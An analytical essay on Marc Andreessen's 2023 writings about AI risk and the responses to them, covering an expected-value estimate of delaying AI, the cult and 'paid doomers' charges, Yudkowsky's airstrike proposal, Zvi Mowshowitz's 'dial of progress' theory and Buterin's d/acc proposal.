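*The techno-optimist's fallacy* identifies the reasoning that may lie behind this. People correctly believe that technological progress has done enormous good on the whole, and they infer that every new technology is good. The writer had abandoned several drafts on the subject, unsure whether anyone really believed this, but then the manifesto came out. Delay could only do harm if every new technology were good, but if one might kill everybody, delay may also do good, and it makes sense to weigh that against the harm.

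A rough calculation, meant purely as an illustration, shows how the comparison works. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. Make the assumption most favourable to Andreessen, that advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths. Delaying it by a year then costs 60 million lives. Extinction would cost 8 billion. The delay saves lives in expectation if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than

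60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075,

or 0.75 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 5 per cent to 4 per cent would be enough, and cutting it from 5 per cent to 4.5 per cent would not.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the threshold falls to 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death but the delay lasted five years, it rises to 3.75 points. Counting future generations lowers it a great deal, because extinction would also prevent their lives. Some people reject this kind of arithmetic altogether, because it trades lives that AI would certainly save for a reduction in a risk that nobody can measure.

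Developers could easily spend the extra year doing nothing about safety, in which case the delay would only lead to more deaths without reducing the risk. A delay could even raise the risk by letting a less careful developer take the lead, which is close to what Andreessen fears from China. So the calculation doesn't support slowing AI for its own sake, and anyone who proposes a pause needs to explain how it would make AI safer.

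It also shows that Andreessen's charge of murder depends on the risk of extinction being very small. If AI would prevent every death and the total risk is below 0.75 per cent, a one-year delay would lose lives in expectation even if it removed all of the risk. If the risk is several per cent, a delay that removed much of it could save far more lives than it lost. Andreessen gives no reason in the manifesto to think that the risk is very small.

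## The charge of caricature and Mowshowitz's explanation of the essays

Most of what Andreessen writes about extinction in the June essay is about the people who fear it. He describes them as a doomsday cult, cover for big companies, professionals "paid to be doomers" and advocates of violence, and he links AI alignment with the policing of speech online. Critics called this a caricature. In places it is, but evidence supports some of the charges.

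### The doomsday cult

Andreessen writes that everyone in the Bay Area can see that "AI risk" has become a cult. He lists earlier California cults, including the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family, and names Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as one of the movement's former wealthy donors. He then quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of the world, inserting AI in square brackets.

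One of his links, to a LessWrong post by a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provides better evidence than anything in his text. She describes secrecy, fear about the end of the world, and mental breakdowns during her time there and around the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Her account gives some support to the claim that parts of the community were unhealthy. But she published it on the community's own forum, where members argued over it in hundreds of comments, which a closed sect would be unlikely to allow.

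The definition fits less well, because in most millenarian stories a purified world follows the disaster and the faithful are rewarded. Andreessen's closest equivalents are "AI bans" for the purified world and, for the reward, believers being at least "acknowledged to have been correct all along". People who expect extinction don't expect a reward, and *AI #15* relays Yoshua Bengio's reminder that most of them badly want to be wrong.

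Andreessen is open to the same charge, since he foresees a "material utopia" and his manifesto has a creed and a list of patron saints. Crooked Timber's *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023) describes a religion of engineers built on "a myth about the world to come". We can't tell from either comparison who is right about AI, because a physicist who warned in 1939 that a new weapon would transform the world would also have fitted much of the definition.

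### Airstrikes and nuclear war

Andreessen says that the believers want restrictions ranging from a ban on AI development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war", and links to Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in Time magazine. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to launch airstrikes on a rogue data centre that a country outside the agreement was building. He also thought that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs.

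Andreessen is right about the airstrikes but exaggerates about nuclear war. Yudkowsky was prepared to risk nuclear war but did not propose it. He wanted states to enforce an agreement, which is very different from the cult violence Andreessen mentions a few lines later. Bombing another country's data centre is still an act of war, and it is reasonable to find the proposal alarming.

Andreessen unfairly presents this as the position of the whole group. In the same passage he links to a newspaper report on a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Some signatories of the extinction statement that May were building such systems, and the statement did not call for a ban.

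The Center for AI Safety followed it with three proposals, which *AI #15* lists: legal liability for harm done by AI, closer scrutiny of how companies develop it, and human oversight of automated systems. Mowshowitz complained that they were too mild because they dealt more with everyday harms than with extinction. The same issue mentions that Jeffrey Ladish, who favoured trying for an indefinite pause, was offering to debate people who worried about extinction but did not favour trying for one. Alan Jacobs, in his notes on Andreessen's essay, agreed that Yudkowsky is "pretty weird" but said he was hardly a typical critic.

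### Baptists, bootleggers and salaries

The Baptists-and-bootleggers argument is Andreessen's fairest. Fortune (2023) reported that he returned to it in July 2023 on a podcast that his own firm sponsors, saying that bad-faith actors had co-opted legitimate calls for regulation to shape the rules in their favour. Many people on the other side share the worry. *AI #15* reports that the AI researcher David Krueger feared pure regulatory capture, mainly because nobody yet knew what an effective rule would look like. Mowshowitz wished that people would apply the usual libertarian suspicion to every regulation, but argued that AI was an exception.

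The Baptists-and-bootleggers argument is a reason to distrust particular rules, but it doesn't establish whether AI is dangerous. Andreessen half concedes this when he writes that the bootleggers win "even when the Baptists are right".

Andreessen also distrusts people who warn about AI while they build it. He quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. It is fair to ask why anyone would keep working on something they think might kill everybody, and *AI #15* lists possible answers from Daniel Eth, who follows AI policy. The builders may think that their own research is harmless, that somebody less careful would otherwise do it, or that advanced AI is worth the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz added that some of them want the money. Vanity is therefore only one possible explanation, though several of the others also reflect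 badly on the builders.

Andreessen's evidence that critics are "paid to be doomers" is poor. He links to universities, think tanks and activist groups. Jacobs followed the Stanford link and found a project by researchers who already worked there and whose report described many benefits of AI along with some concerns. That doesn't support Andreessen's claim. Jacobs called his description of such people "a plain old lie", which is harsher than the evidence justifies, since Andreessen may not have read the report.

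*AI #15* endorses an estimate by the pseudonymous AI writer Janus that only about 300 people worked on existential risk full time, and that they could have been making a lot of money in technology or finance. If that is right, they did not choose the subject out of greed. They could still be biased, because a researcher whose job and friendships depend on a danger may be slow to notice that it is shrinking.

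If a salary makes a safety researcher a bootlegger, Andreessen's investments make him one too. TIME observed that he was selling a future in which he was heavily invested, and that his firm had backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023.

### Bulverism

*AI #15* reports that the programmer Paul Crowley called Andreessen's way of arguing Bulverism, which means explaining why an opponent holds a view instead of showing that the view is false. C. S. Lewis coined the term and named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father prove something about triangles and his mother reply that his father only says so because he is a man.

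"Caricature" fits the pages on cults and salaries but not the whole essay, because Andreessen first gives his category-error argument and asks for a testable hypothesis. Discussing motives is also sometimes reasonable. The extinction statement contained no argument and impressed people because of who had signed it, and when people ask to be believed on authority, it is sensible to ask what they stand to gain. But most of the people Andreessen was dismissing had also published arguments, and their motives have no bearing on whether those arguments are sound.

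### Speech policing and the word "alignment"

Andreessen says the term "AI alignment" replaced "AI safety" when people concerned with hate speech and misinformation partly took over the movement. He says the original group was frustrated and now prefers "AI notkilleveryoneism".

People did use that last term, half as a joke, and their frustration was real. But he has the order wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute called its 2014 research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and in 2016 Yudkowsky gave a talk called *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start*. AI companies only later came to use the word commonly for training chatbots to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. "AI safety" was never only about extinction either. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of the best-known papers with the phrase in its title, uses the example of a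 cleaning robot that might knock over a vase.

People worried about extinction and people worried about social harms were often rivals. In *AI #15*, Mowshowitz quotes Noah Giansiracusa, who wanted more attention on AI's present harms and accused effective altruists of promoting extinction risk to repair their reputation after Bankman-Fried's fall. The statistician Nate Silver replied that this would be "a hell of long con", because effective altruists had been talking about the subject for 10 or 20 years. The same issue quotes the researcher Nora Belrose, who objected to training chatbots to be harmless. She argued that a system has to plan against a determined user to stop them from doing harm, and that such planning could make the system dangerous.

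Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) noted that Andreessen gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far. His evidence comes from social media. He could make a stronger argument, which is that a technique that makes AI reliably do what its developers want would also work for developers who want to censor, or whose government orders them to. Alignment researchers need an answer to that, whatever their politics.

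### Critics who share his optimism

Dwarkesh Patel opened his reply by listing views he shares with Andreessen, which are nearly the opposite of those held by the speech police in Andreessen's essay. Patel thinks people grossly overstate the risks of misinformation and inequality from AI, and that naive attempts to regulate it would probably do more harm than good. He thinks it would be very bad if China overtook the United States. He also believes that technology has made life far better, and he expects abundance if researchers solve alignment.

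Silver, who also worries about existential risk from AI, went through the manifesto's 108 or so statements and agreed with 84 per cent of them. Axios thought the passage on AI and medicine would have made a powerful case if Andreessen had stopped before his list of enemies.

That list puts "existential risk" beside "de-growth", as if people who fear AI also want a smaller economy. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine. The writer admitted that a few people see nothing good in the technology, and named Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who believes generative AI has no positive use. But her reason is the commercial incentives of big technology companies, not a fear of extinction.

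Yudkowsky would stop the AI development that Andreessen wants to accelerate, and agreement about housing or medicine does not make those policies compatible. But the optimism the critics share with Andreessen makes it harder to explain their worry as a dislike of progress.

### The single dial of progress

In *The Dial of Progress*, Mowshowitz guesses at why Andreessen and Tyler Cowen, both of whom he thought well-meaning, had argued so badly. He doesn't go through Andreessen's essay point by point or show where it goes wrong.

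He suggests that the two men picture a single dial controlling all progress. Turning it down means more required permissions and restrictions on everything people do, from AI to energy and housing, and turning it up means fewer. They believe society will decline if the dial goes down and prosper if it goes up.

The ideal policy would be to promote progress in general, with one narrow exception for AI that might kill everyone. On this theory, Andreessen and Cowen think public debate is too crude to make that exception. They expect voters and officials to hear any warning about AI as a complaint about progress in general. The resulting rules would protect established companies and restrict ordinary uses of AI while doing little about the real danger, and the same caution would spread to other fields. If so, the responsible thing is to cheer for progress as loudly as possible, and it hardly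 matters whether each argument is correct. Experts can still work quietly on extinction risk, and Mowshowitz notes that Cowen has supported private technical efforts.

The theory also explains why they concentrate on AI. Mowshowitz thinks supporters of progress are losing almost everywhere else, so they defend AI as their last good hope.

His main parallel is Covid. In March 2020 Robin Hanson proposed deliberately infecting young people under controlled conditions and then isolating them, to reduce the total harm. Cowen referred to the weak Dutch lockdown as "Hansonian Netherlands". Hanson objected that he wanted infection combined with isolation, not an uncontrolled epidemic. Cowen replied that governments can send only "a very blunt set of messages", and agreed that letting small groups choose infection would in practice get mixed up with letting the virus spread unchecked.

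Mowshowitz thinks the Covid debate did mostly shrink to two camps, one for more restrictions and one for fewer. But he remembers that people slowly became more sensible about masks, surfaces, meeting outdoors and singing. He credits those who kept insisting on the details for this, and concludes that the dial "somewhat exists".

Mowshowitz writes that people who believe in it may come to treat arguments as soldiers, judging them by whether they help their side. He thinks this explains the name-calling and the Bulverism. He sympathises but asks everyone to stop, because if only a narrow policy could prevent extinction, somebody has to get the details right.

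He would himself turn such a dial up as far as it would realistically go, even though he thinks AI might kill everyone. His reason is that people in a richer and more hopeful society would feel less desperate for AI and would make better decisions about it. He therefore sees Andreessen as a natural ally, and offers him several trades:

- Both sides could drop the rhetoric and discuss honestly how far the dial theory is true and which measures would reduce the risk.
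- People worried about extinction could put less effort into mass persuasion and more into AI companies and key officials, in return for private support.
- They could ask for heavy investment in safety instead of a slowdown. Mowshowitz mentions Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion of spending about as much on preventing disaster as on making AI more capable.
- They could campaign harder for progress in housing, energy, immigration and science. In exchange, believers in the dial could turn their attention to those fields too, and politely decline to discuss extinction instead of dismissing it with bad arguments.

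In August he discussed the theory with the economist Russ Roberts. According to EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023), the theory is that the debate is shallow because people assume everyone must be for or against technological progress.

### Whether the theory is right

Mowshowitz has decent evidence about Cowen, whose remarks on Covid come close to stating the theory. He has much less about Andreessen, who does not seem to have publicly confirmed or denied it. Shin reported Andreessen saying that hysteria had reached Washington and he needed to answer it. That is consistent with Mowshowitz's theory, but also with Andreessen simply believing what he wrote. Andreessen has probably not changed his mind, since on 1 January 2026 his firm reposted the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) defend the manifesto's optimism.

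Mowshowitz accuses Andreessen of Bulverism but does the same thing himself, explaining Andreessen's arguments by his motives without first showing that the arguments are wrong. His version is much kinder, and he asks to hear the real explanation if his is wrong. But it assumes that the June essay is bad, so it is of no use to readers who find the essay convincing.

Readers on LessWrong raised other objections. One pointed out that governments slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping technology as a whole, so there must be more than one dial. This is a strong objection to the dial as a description of the world, though Andreessen might still believe there is only one. He could also take nuclear power as a warning, since the manifesto blames the precautionary principle for holding back a clean source of energy. A society that can restrict one technology and leave others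 alone may still choose the wrong one to restrict.

The same commenter thought the theory is flattering to the people who use it. In the commenter's view, they assume the public can't follow a careful argument, offer a crude one, and then cite the crude debate as proof. The commenter blamed this habit for the confusion over masks, when officials said masks didn't work instead of explaining that hospitals needed them more. If people could manage only one dial, the commenter added, they should turn it down, because they could never handle technologies more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

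Another commenter doubted that safety advocates could deliver their side of a trade, because AI is frightening enough that a mass movement against it may arise whatever they do. The commenter added that such a movement might be worse without the advocates' help.

A reader of Patel's reply had a simpler explanation, that Andreessen was promoting his investments, as the reader thought he had done with cryptocurrency. This explanation needs no theory about public debate, but it explains Cowen less well. It is also hard to tell whether Andreessen was saying what suited his portfolio or had invested in what he believed. He had been enthusiastic about software for decades, and he could easily have had both motives.

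### Choosing which technologies to speed up

Two replies to the October manifesto assume that society can speed up some technologies and slow down others. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses ours. He argues that markets won't automatically produce what is safest, so people should deliberately speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. His examples include vaccines, better indoor air, secure software, and tools that help the public judge what is true. He calls this "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. He also fears a world in which one company or government controls the most powerful AI, a concern close to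 Andreessen's.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, made a related case in *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*. He accepts that technology has brought enormous benefits, but wants people to steer it by humanist values instead of trusting that faster progress will turn out well by itself.

Both proposals depend on telling helpful technologies from dangerous ones in advance, which is often hard. Software that finds security flaws, for example, helps both engineers who want to fix them and criminals who want to exploit them. Buterin and Ngo also need voters and officials to support some kinds of technology while holding back others, and believers in the single dial think voters and officials cannot do this.
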